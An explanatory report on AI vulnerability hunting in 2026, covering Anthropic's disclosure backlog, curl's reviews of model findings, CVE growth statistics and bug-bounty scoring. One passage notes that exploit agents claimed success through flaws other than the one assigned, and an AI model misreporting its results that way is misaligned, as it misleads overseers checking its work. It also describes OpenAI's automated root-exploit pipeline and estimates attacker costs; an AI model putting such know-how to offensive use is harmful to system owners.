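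False findings could account for a large part of the gap only if the unreviewed candidates were much more likely to be false than the reviewed ones. At May's confirmation rate of 90.8%, about 2,100 of the 23,019 candidates would be false. The rate may well be lower among unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings and a candidate can be just an untested hypothesis. But even if half of the unreviewed candidates were false, more than 12,000 real flaws would remain, or about 100 for every published CVE. VulnCheck noted in June that many candidates might be rejected during triage, but that the backlog would be a serious problem anyway.

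Disclosure deadlines explain only part of the low CVE count in July. Anthropic's policy gave maintainers 90 days before it published details, so any report it had sent after 22 April was still private when VulnCheck counted. If this delay were the main cause, CVEs would have appeared in large numbers as the deadlines passed. Every report from the May total was at least 90 days old by 20 August, but the whole programme had 230 CVEs by 2 November. Even if all of them belonged to the 1,596 findings reported by May, they would cover 14% of those findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a count of 442 from a wider search that includes credits in CVE records and Linux kernel commits, which would raise the share to 28%.

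Anthropic also missed its own deadlines. VulnCheck counted more than 150 overdue findings in July. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed 90 days without publication and gave their maintainers another 30 days. For new reports from January 2027, Anthropic is cutting the period before publication to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest.

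Fixes without a CVE can't explain much of the total, because there were so few fixes. The dashboard showed 97 in May and, according to Garrity, 421 in early September, so the July number was probably in between. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's statement that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE or a GitHub advisory.

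Within a single project, however, the effect can be large. *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, an encryption library. His team received 74 reports from Anthropic's scanner, of which 2 were false and 5 received CVEs. Counting only CVEs would have missed 67 of the 72 findings that weren't false. Such undercounts will matter more as maintainers work through the reports.

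The main cause of the gap was a shortage of people to check the findings, followed by a shortage of people to fix them. Techzine reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity bugs disclosed to them. These bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. 126 is a poor measure of how many flaws the model found, but it is also no evidence that all 23,019 were real.

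#### Duplicates and mismatched records

In its November analysis, VulnCheck raises a better objection than the small number of CVEs. The number of findings marked as duplicates on the ledger rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,650 in early November, when another 419 were listed as withdrawn. VulnCheck asks how the confirmation rate could rise to 94.2% at the same time.

VulnCheck is right that 94.2% doesn't measure the share of findings that were both real and new, because the rate covers only findings that a firm reviewed and counts duplicates as true. The duplicates seem to have come mainly from reports that Anthropic sent without checking them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by 8 October. The November dashboard counts 3,225, and the company attributes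 the fall mainly to duplicates of its own findings. If so, roughly a third of the unchecked reports added nothing new, and maintainers still had to read them.

The ledger and the dashboard also differ on how many findings have been fixed. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) found only 27 patches among the ledger's 1,611 entries on 21 July, although the dashboard had reported 97 in May. By November the ledger listed 217 fixes and the dashboard 629. One possible reason is that Anthropic withholds many details until a finding's disclosure period ends. Garrity suspects that nobody checked the ledger properly. Until Anthropic reconciles the two counts, outsiders can inspect the 217 fixes in the ledger but have only the company's claim for the dashboard's total.

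### What curl's maintainers accepted

The clearest test of a model's findings is to have the program's maintainers review them. Two such tests have involved curl, a tool that transfers data over networks and runs on billions of devices.

@IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026) describes the first. In May 2026 somebody with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and passed the report to Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a post in which Stenberg wrote that the curl security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one. Three were false positives about limitations already described in curl's documentation. The fifth was an ordinary bug with no security consequence.

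The accepted flaw was low severity. The report also described about 20 bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found few errors among those. The model was therefore quite good at spotting faulty code in curl and much worse at judging whether a fault was a security problem.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. He had seen no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, though he noted that they had the advantage of going first, when the easier bugs were still there. Curl is also among the most heavily tested programs of its kind. One accepted flaw out of five is a valid result for that scan, but the sample is too small to estimate the model's usual precision.

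The second, larger test used OSS Scanner, a free service Anthropic opened in October 2026 that scans open-source projects and sends them Claude's findings without human review. Curl's maintainers joined, partly because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in their code. On 5 November they received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the model had rated one as medium and 44 as low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

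According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of the claims by 9 November. Of these, it had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. On 14 November, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, counted five confirmed vulnerabilities among all 45 claims, a precision of about 11%, and described almost all the rest as "just bugs".

Other checks of the same service gave very different results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other reports, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, said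 that even Anthropic's unreviewed reports were as good as, and sometimes better than, those his team got from people.

These results are compatible because the judges answered different questions about different samples. The curl team counts a report as a vulnerability only if it reaches the project's lowest severity level, and treats anything below that as an ordinary bug (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Most of the rejected November findings were real faults in the code, so a judge who asked only whether the bug existed might have given the scanner a score close to the one the penetration testers gave it. The testers looked at findings the model rated as serious, whereas 44 of curl's 45 were at the bottom of the scale, where a small disagreement about risk turns a vulnerability into a bug.

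A precision figure for AI bug hunting is hard to interpret unless readers also know how severe the findings were and who judged them.

### Trail of Bits and AISLE

The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar programme with OpenAI, called Patch the Planet. According to OpenAI, engineers set the goals and refined the instructions, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, built testing tools and discarded weak candidates. People therefore direct more of the work than they do in OSS Scanner.

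On its public tracker, Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Of these, 466 have a fix merged into the project's code, 213 have a fix awaiting a decision, and the remaining 1,357 are labelled "reported + confirmed". Trail of Bits says the total includes reports that were closed during triage, so some of the reports labelled "confirmed" must be closed ones. The tracker therefore can't be used to calculate a reliable confirmation rate.

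The most reliable figure is the 466 merged fixes, 23% of the total. This share is nearly twice the patched share on Anthropic's dashboard. One reason may be that almost every listed report comes with a proposed fix, which leaves the maintainer with less to do. The two shares also measure slightly different things, because a maintainer may merge a small correction without agreeing that it closes a security hole.

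The total also depends on what counts as one bug. Many of the tracker's entries concern Scapy, a program for analysing network traffic. Dozens of these are for malformed messages that stop Scapy from recording traffic, with a separate entry for each type of message. Another team might have grouped them into a handful of reports.

SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* credits AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with its own AI system, with six of the 18 CVEs that curl fixed in one release. The oldest flaw had been in the code since March 2001. Curl's maintainers had accepted all six of AISLE's findings, so each is stronger evidence than an item on a developer's list of candidates. But a count of credits leaves out rejected reports, so it can show that a system finds real flaws but not how often it is wrong.

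### OpenAI's Linux experiment

None of these programmes routinely tests how far an attacker could get with a flaw, but OpenAI did so in an experiment it published on 4 November 2026. It used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most cloud servers. The goal was local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains "root", or complete control of it.

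The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes a five-stage process. Agents selected parts of the kernel to search and proposed flaws. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated test machine and kept the evidence. Exploit agents then tried to turn the reproduced flaws into working attacks, and other agents wrote patches. Finally, human researchers reviewed the results before reporting them.

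The search covered about 7% of the kernel's code, or 2.8 million lines, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. The numbers at each step come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026):

- 2,308 candidate flaws, found within 12 hours
- 1,724 flaws reproduced, or 74.7% of the candidates
- 1,169 working root exploits, along with 291 demonstrations that a flaw leaked information
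- 948 distinct vulnerabilities behind those root exploits, or 41% of the candidates

The run cost $1,213,430 in charges for using the model, which is about $1,280 for each of the 948.

#### How OpenAI checked success

A root exploit is easier to verify than most findings, because it either gives an ordinary user control of the machine or it doesn't. OpenAI ran the attempts on machines with the usual desktop Linux protections switched on. It was harder to determine which flaw an exploit had used.

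In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them gained root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. Mythos Preview had done the same in some of its ExploitGym successes. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. Merging exploits that came from the same flaw then reduced the count from 1,169 to 948. Counting the agents' claims without this merging would have overstated the number of distinct flaws by about a quarter.

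Confirmation from outside OpenAI is still incomplete. When the analysis ended after ten days, Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and prepared fixes for another 43, and 299 more had been publicly reported and were under discussion. Together these make up 43% of the total. Not all of them were new discoveries, because other researchers were reporting kernel flaws at the same time. By early November OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports but not all of them, so the full figure of 948 depends on OpenAI's own checks.

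The comparison with earlier models suggests rapid progress. ENTER.CO reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 root exploits in July for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run produced almost six times as many at about 40% of the price. Some of the gain could come from a better scaffold rather than the new model, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

#### What the experiment leaves out

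A local exploit is useful only to someone who already has an account or a running program on the machine. The experiment therefore covers a middle stage of an attack, after the break-in but before the attacker has to find data, avoid notice or keep access.

The main test also used one standard desktop system. OpenAI made a second attempt on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a hardened kernel that Google uses for a bug-bounty programme. The agents produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, so hardening the kernel didn't make each exploit much more expensive. Google's programme had accepted 26 exploits for previously unknown flaws in 2026. Google had not judged OpenAI's 21, so the estimate that they would earn about $1.5 million depends on Google accepting them.

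OpenAI's larger valuation is even weaker. It multiplies 948 exploits by the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for one of this kind, which gives $18.9 million to $66.3 million. Those prizes reflect how rare such exploits used to be. Nobody has offered to buy 948 of them at those prices, and selling that many would probably push the price down.

### What an attacker with fewer resources could do

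Most attackers have worse models and smaller budgets than these companies, and no panel of experts to check their results. Judging by the bug hunts, some of these disadvantages seem to matter more than others.

Lacking the best model does not greatly hinder the search for flaws. In Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*, Stenberg says that none of a record batch of AI-found flaws in curl came from Mythos, and that there are plenty of other good models. Anthropic also reports that different models increasingly find the same bugs, even though it has a commercial interest in its models seeming special. OpenAI's results from July and October suggest that the newest model has a larger advantage in building exploits than in finding flaws. Access to source code may also matter. The searches of curl, wolfSSL and Linux all used the source code,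 which an attacker targeting a company's private software usually doesn't have.

Money is a smaller obstacle than the headline of $1.2 million suggests, because an attacker may need only one exploit. OpenAI's run cost about $526 per candidate, and 41% of candidates led to a distinct root exploit. If those averages held for a small search and each candidate were independent of the others, five candidates would cost about $2,600 and give at least one exploit with a probability of

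1 − (1 − 0.41)^5 ≈ 0.93

This estimate is optimistic for the attacker. A smaller search doesn't proportionally reduce the work of choosing where to look, and someone with a weaker model would succeed less often. The $526 also leaves out the wages of the people who designed the system. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, an organised criminal group could afford it.

Attackers differ most from developers in how much review they need. Anthropic's programme is slow because people have to read, rate and report thousands of findings without wasting maintainers' time. An attacker can discard everything that doesn't work on a test machine, so false findings waste only some computing time. An exploit that gains root access is also just as useful to an attacker if it relies on a different flaw from the one intended. The small number of patches and CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard is therefore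 not evidence that an attacker would be equally slow.

The large number of candidates also doesn't measure how many flaws an attacker could use. Of the 45 candidate vulnerabilities that Claude identified in curl, maintainers had accepted five by mid-November, and Claude had rated nearly all 45 as low severity. An attacker needs a serious flaw that is present on the victim's machine and that the attacker can reach. Few of the published findings have met that need so far, since VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic.

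Attackers also have less time than before to use a secret flaw. Of the findings Anthropic had revealed by September, somebody else had fixed 18 before the company reported them. In the Linux experiment, 403 of the 948 flaws had a fix or had been publicly reported and were under discussion when the ten days of analysis ended. An attacker who had saved one of these for later would soon have lost the advantage of surprise, though the exploit would still work on any machine whose owner hadn't installed the update.

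## Counts of published vulnerabilities

Anthropic's scanning of open-source software had led to 230 CVEs by early November 2026. Many other people now search for flaws with AI, and most don't publish a dashboard. The full list of CVEs includes the flaws they find, but it also includes flaws found without AI, and readers can't tell from most records which are which. News reports still often treat the list as a measure of what AI can do, because it has grown so fast in 2026.

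### How a flaw becomes a CVE

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it to the software's maker. If the maker is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it decides whether the flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier, assigns one and publishes a record. If the maker isn't a CNA, the finder can go to another CNA that covers the product, such as GitHub for many open-source projects. If no other CNA covers it, the flaw goes to a CNA of last resort. According to notes from a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, queues at the CNAs of last resort are growing because AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects that nobody is clearly responsible for.

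The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies CVE records and enriches them with severity scores, lists of affected products and the type of weakness. The volume of records has overwhelmed it. Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* (2026) reports that on 15 April 2026 NIST announced it would enrich only flaws that are known to have been exploited, or that are in software the federal government uses or in designated critical software. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that NIST also moved about 29,000 older entries into a "Not Scheduled" category. These changes do not affect the number of published CVEs, but they make it harder to tell how serious the flaws are.

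The date on a CVE record is the day it was published. The flaw may be decades old, like the one in curl that dated from 2001, and the finder may have reported it months before publication. Vendors also hold fixes back to release them together, as Microsoft does on the second Tuesday of each month. Matching monthly counts to the release dates of AI models is therefore risky, because a jump in October can come from searches people ran in July with an older model.

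The number in a CVE identifier can be higher than the count of vulnerabilities published that year, because CVE Numbering Authorities reserve numbers in advance and don't use all of them. Microsoft fixed an Outlook flaw in November under the number CVE-2026-124194, when the year's total was roughly 95,000 according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

### The rise in 2026

The research group Epoch AI counts the records published each month by all CNAs. The table shows its counts for 2025 and 2026, from *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), beside a forecast from *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), which used data up to the end of April.

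| Month | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 5,326 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 5,498 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 5,761 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 5,499 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,924 | 5,736 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 5,784 |
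| November | 3,009 | 12,087 (to the 21st) | 5,593 |

The 2026 column totals about 100,900, more than twice the 47,801 for all of 2025. Other counts for recent months are close to these. International Business Times' *Patchpocalypse* (2026) gives nearly 17,500 new NVD entries for October, within 3% of Epoch AI's count.

Google's figures show a slower rise than Epoch AI's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Its monthly count rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's count is 18% higher than Epoch AI's in January and 12% lower in August, so disclosures more than doubled in Google's data and nearly tripled in Epoch AI's. Google may date flaws by their first disclosure instead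 of by the CVE record, which would shift some of them into earlier months. A growth rate calculated from one dataset's January figure and the other's August figure would be wrong.

Counts for a single company differ too. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports 1,093 CVEs in Microsoft's November release, while IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026) reports 1,235. The larger count includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser that the smaller one leaves out.

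#### Which suppliers account for it

The rise was uneven, and part of it came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Vulnerability reports across GitHub quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) compared suppliers' CVE counts for the year up to May with those of a year earlier. GitHub's grew by 476%, Chrome's by 563%, VMware's by 181%, Apache's by 170% and Mozilla's by 157%. GitHub told Garrity that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of its volume and no project for more than about 7%, so one prolific reporter can't explain its growth.

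Large vendors dominated the next phase. Epoch AI (2026) separately tracked high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux kernel project. These organisations had never published more than about 490 such CVEs in a month before the Mythos announcement, but they published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

According to Epoch AI's totals for all CNAs, high- and critical-severity CVEs rose by about 2,500 a month between March and July. The 21 organisations account for at least 2,000 of that increase, or four fifths. They are not a typical sample, because about half of them took part in Project Glasswing and so had early access to Mythos Preview. Their fivefold rise is useful for studying what happens when companies with money and a strong model search their own code, but it probably overstates the change at other software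 makers over the same months.

The big vendors have kept releasing more security fixes. NDTV reports that Google released 3,686 for Chrome on computers between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Microsoft's fixes rose from 1,209 to 4,265 and Oracle's from 1,379 to 3,561. The combined increase of about 8,700 is at most a fifth of the increase in all CVEs between the same periods, so most of the growth over the whole year came from many smaller sources.

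### A forecast that was out of date by July

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that FIRST's February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. At mid-year FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000, or exactly 65,632 according to Gamblin, a member of its forecasting team.

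The revised forecast of 66,000 is only 11% above February's median, although APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes CVE volume as running more than 46% above the original forecast. Gamblin measured the change against a different February figure, 43,757, and his new figure is 50% above that.

The NVD had recorded 45,207 flaws in 2026 by 27 July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026). For the year to end at the forecast 66,000, publication would have had to fall to about 4,000 a month, lower than in any month since January. The forecast and the count conflict because the forecast used data only up to April. Gamblin's monthly projections imply about 36,900 CVEs by the end of July, and the count on 27 July was already more than 8,000 higher.

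Gamblin had warned that his model assumed publication would continue under the same conditions. He said volumes could be lower if GitHub finished adding identifiers for older flaws or VulnCheck's output levelled off. Instead, the total passed 66,000 in September. FIRST doesn't appear to have published a later revision. At the pace of early November, the year would end near 124,000, above the top of the interval FIRST gave in February.

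### Looking for a break in the series

CVE counts were rising long before language models could find flaws. To attribute part of the increase to AI, an analyst first has to show that growth sped up at about the time models gained this ability. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* describes such a test on monthly counts from 2017 onwards.

The company used a segmented Poisson model. Poisson models suit counts of events, and "segmented" means that the growth rate may change at a date the data determine. With one change, the model can be written as

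log(λₜ) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here λₜ is the expected number of CVEs in month t, b is the growth rate before the break, τ is the month of the break, and c is the change in the growth rate afterwards. Because the equation is for the logarithm of λₜ, each segment has a constant percentage growth rate.

Adding breaks always makes a model fit past data better, so Empirical Security chose between versions with the Bayesian Information Criterion:

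BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

L measures how well the model fits, n is the number of months and k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate. A lower score is better, and every extra break raises the first term. A break stays in the model only if the better fit lowers the score by more than the first term raises it.

The chosen model put the acceleration in CVE publication in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI bug hunting didn't cause it. Empirical Security also checked each of the 100 most prolific CNAs for recent changes and found a measurable acceleration in the last 18 months at only 24. Some, such as VulnCheck and VulnDB, had been speeding up since they started publishing, so their growth needn't be a response to AI.

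This is good evidence that AI did not cause every increase since 2022, but it is weak evidence about the second half of 2026, because the analysis predates the autumn surge. Nine years of data can also easily outweigh a few unusual months at the end. The date of the break is less certain than it looks. Under a Poisson model, a month with an average of 4,000 CVEs would typically vary by about 63 in either direction. Epoch AI's counts rose from 3,009 in November 2025 to 5,432 in December, so the real series is far more erratic than the model allows, and ordinary swings can show up as changes in trend. Empirical Security warns that its model is poor at predicting future numbers and fits badly where a CNA publishes quarterly.

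A rougher comparison includes the later data. By Epoch AI's counts, the number of CVEs published grew by 40% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Growth of 20% in 2026 would have produced about 50,000 CVEs by 21 November, and growth of 40% about 58,000. The actual number was 100,900, which is 43,000 to 51,000 more than if the old trend had continued. Most of these additional CVEs appeared after July.

### What makes a flaw "AI-found"

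CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found by AI, which makes it hard to tell how much of the surplus is due to AI. A record can credit the finder, and some credits name an AI system, but a researcher who used one doesn't have to mention it. Counting these flaws therefore requires searching credits, advisories and blog posts and judging each case.

It can be difficult to judge whether a flaw should count as found by AI. Naveen Sunkavally found a serious flaw in ActiveMQ, a messaging program, by giving Claude the source code, a few basic prompts and a test server. Garrity quotes him describing the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Under a strict definition, this flaw might not count because a person chose the target and checked the result, while a looser definition might include every case in which a researcher asked a chatbot to explain some code. By contrast,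 Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that an AI agent from the company Hacktron autonomously found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software.

Two finders can also discover the same flaw separately. Hackaday quotes the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, as saying it has seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. A flaw gets one CVE no matter how many people find it, so there are more discoveries than records, and the credit may go to whoever reported first.

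Many AI-found flaws never get a CVE identifier. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's view that public data significantly undercount these flaws, partly because cloud companies fix flaws in their own running services without requesting identifiers. Companies can also publish CVEs without describing how they found the flaws. Garrity suspected that Chrome's increase came from a mix of Mythos Preview and Google's own models, but he had no confirmation of which tools Google used.

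The CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026 produced no proposal for a tag to mark AI-found flaws, though it would have been a natural place for one. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered, and many reported a large rise in submissions, in some cases tenfold or more. The discussion covered duplicates, false reports, missing product data and overworked maintainers. Participants supported further work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program. The agreed follow-up was a wider survey, a blog post and a search for projects that working groups could take on.

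### Attributed flaws against the total

VulnCheck found 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI for January to June 2026, according to NDTV, which adds that such counts vary widely depending on who does the counting. That is 3.0% of Epoch AI's total of 34,904 vulnerabilities for the same months. It is 2.3% of the 45,207 in the NVD for the year to 27 July, but that total covers almost four more weeks.

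The first half of 2026 had about 11,300 more CVEs than the first half of 2025. The 1,061 flaws publicly credited to AI would explain only about 9% of that rise, even if nobody would have found any of them without AI.

The increase probably comes partly from flaws that AI found without being credited and partly from other causes. AI could explain the whole increase only if it found more than ten times as many flaws as VulnCheck could attribute to it. That is possible, since Google and other large vendors disclose little about individual finds, but the attributed count can't confirm it. The 1,061 is best read as a minimum for the number of published flaws in which AI played some part.

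### Other causes of the rise

When new bodies start issuing CVEs, the total rises even if people find no more flaws than before. After the Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024, it began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes that previously wouldn't have received them. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* (2026) reports that Google counted about 5,000 kernel CVEs in the period it studied and saw no exploited zero-day among them. The kernel's new CVEs probably explain some of the growth in 2024. New issuers can't explain why 21 organisations that were already issuing CVEs published five times their previous record of serious flaws in July 2026.

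A change in what existing CNAs record is harder to rule out. APNIC lists cleared backlogs and the growth of GitHub's advisories among the causes that FIRST identified, and Gamblin considered GitHub's work on older flaws important enough to affect the year's total. But if CNAs had mainly started assigning numbers to trivial bugs, the less serious categories should have grown fastest, and Epoch AI's severity data don't fit that pattern.

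| Severity | October 2025 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 304 | 1,610 | 5.3 times |
| High | 1,414 | 6,881 | 4.9 times |
| Medium | 1,963 | 6,975 | 3.6 times |
| Low | 145 | 671 | 4.6 times |
| Unknown | 409 | 867 | 2.1 times |

High and critical flaws rose from 41% of the total to 50%. Some of this rise could come from inflated ratings, as a speaker at the CVE Program's forum warned that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity. Epoch AI uses the CNA's rating where there is one, so finders' inflated claims affect the share only if the CNA accepts them.

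The growth in software, which companies now write faster with AI, probably explains only part of the rise in published flaws. October's count was four times that of a year earlier, and the amount of software in use surely didn't quadruple in twelve months. Google tracked over 1,500 flaws disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software, one of the fastest-growing kinds, but these were only about 2.5% of the disclosures it counted. Help Net Security reported in December that CVEs were up 114% on all of 2025, while patches in the catalogue of Ivanti, a company that sells patching tools, were up only 22%. Each update now closes many more flaws, as one would expect if people were searching existing programs harder.

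More searching is the strongest rival explanation, and Epoch AI acknowledges it. After April, companies had good reason to hunt for flaws before somebody with a comparable model did, and some would have found more with their old methods by assigning more staff. GitHub's figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra people contributed. If reports quadrupled while the number of reporters slightly more than doubled, the average reporter sent in a little under twice as many, so about half of the growth, in multiplicative terms, came from extra people.

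Those extra people should not be subtracted from AI's share, however, because many of them may have started looking for flaws when a model made it possible. The same applies to a company that scans its whole code base because a scan has become cheap. Measuring AI's ability requires knowing how many flaws people find for a given amount of effort with and without a model, and CVE records contain no information about effort.

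AI is still the most plausible main cause of the surge since the spring. The increase is too sudden to come from growth in software and too broad to come from one CNA's change of policy. It was steep at companies with early access to strong models, and Mozilla and Microsoft have both described AI systems finding flaws in their products. The evidence is not enough to estimate what percentage of the increase AI caused. Almost all of it concerns defenders, because a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to request a CVE.

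### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

Google compared the flaws it identified as probably discovered by AI with all others from 2026. Half of the first group allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own program on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google also applied its own risk ratings, which differ from the standard severity scores.

| | Likely found by AI | Others |
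|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Rated low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Rated medium risk | 58% | 28% |

The two groups differ almost entirely in their shares of low-risk and medium-risk vulnerabilities. The share rated high was 3% or 4% in both groups, so the figures don't show that AI finds a larger proportion of the worst flaws.

Google's explanation is that the result largely reflects where researchers point their tools. They set AI agents to work on infrastructure and on the boundaries between users with different privileges, where a flaw is likely to matter. An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that 60% of flaws in server software and 20% of flaws in everything else allow remote code execution, whoever finds them. If 75% of AI-found flaws are in server software, the share that allow it is

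0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

If only 15% of the other flaws are in server software, their share is

0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%

The choice of targets alone can therefore produce Google's two figures, even if AI and people find the same vulnerabilities in the same program.

Publicity could add to the gap. A start-up will announce that its agent found a way to take over a server, but it may publish a flaw that merely crashes a program without mentioning AI, which would put that flaw in the comparison group. "Remote code execution" is also a loose category. Hackaday points to a flaw in Windows Paint that Microsoft classed this way even though Microsoft itself described the code as running locally. A fairer test would compare AI-found and human-found flaws in the same programs over the same months, with one person rating them all without knowing how each was found.

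## AI agents in bug-bounty rankings

A CVE record shows that somebody found a flaw, but not how many of that person's other reports were wrong. Bug-bounty platforms track both valid and invalid reports. Companies use these platforms to invite outsiders to test their systems, then judge each report and often pay for the valid ones. HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, also ranks the people and companies that submit reports. In June 2025, XBOW, an AI system built by a start-up of the same name, reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking.

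XBOW earned that rank on live systems whose owners had no reason to favor it, so the rank is better evidence of hacking ability than a score on practice puzzles. But HackerOne ranks by total points, and it awards some points for things that have little to do with breaking into a company.

### How a report becomes a rank

Someone first checks whether the flaw in a new report is real and within the programme's rules. At the software company GitLab, HackerOne's staff validate the report and GitLab usually doesn't check it again, according to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*. If the flaw is valid, the report becomes "triaged" and, after a fix, "resolved". HackerOne's *Report States* defines an "informative" report as one that contains something useful but needs no immediate action, and a "not applicable" report as one that contains no valid security issue.

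Whether a bug report is accepted depends on the programme as well as the flaw. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar*, the company closes some categories of report as not applicable, including reports of missing security headers that don't demonstrate an attack. Another company might accept the same report.

Each verdict changes the reporter's "reputation", which starts at 100. The main rules in HackerOne's *Reputation* are as follows.

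| Verdict or payment | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report, filed while the original was open and private | +2 |
| Informative, or withdrawn by the reporter as not applicable | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty at least one standard deviation above the programme's average | +50 |
| Any other bounty above the average | +25 |
| Bounty up to one standard deviation below the average | +15 |
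| Smaller bounty | +10 |

A valid report therefore earns 7 points without a bounty and between 17 and 57 with one. The bounty points depend on what each programme normally pays. A $1,500 bounty would earn 50 points in a programme with an average bounty of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $400. The same bounty would earn 10 points in a programme with an average of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $2,000.

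The penalties are mild enough for volume to pay. If a share *p* of someone's unpaid reports is valid and the rest are "not applicable", the score rises as long as

7p − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p > 5/12 ≈ 42%

If every valid report also earns the smallest bounty, the threshold falls to 5/22, or about 23%. Informative reports carry no penalty, however many there are.

HackerOne publishes two averages meant to show quality. *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average verdict points per report and Impact as the average bounty points per bounty. Signal leaves out duplicates and informative reports, so someone with 100 valid reports and 300 informative ones could have a perfect Signal of 7.

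HackerOne's *Leaderboards* lists separate tables by country, type of flaw and type of programme, most of them based on reputation gained in a chosen period. The formula in HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* multiplies reputation by the reporter's percentiles for Signal and Impact, which makes it harder to reach the top just by submitting many reports. XBOW ranked first in the US on a table that used reputation.

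### How XBOW got to first place

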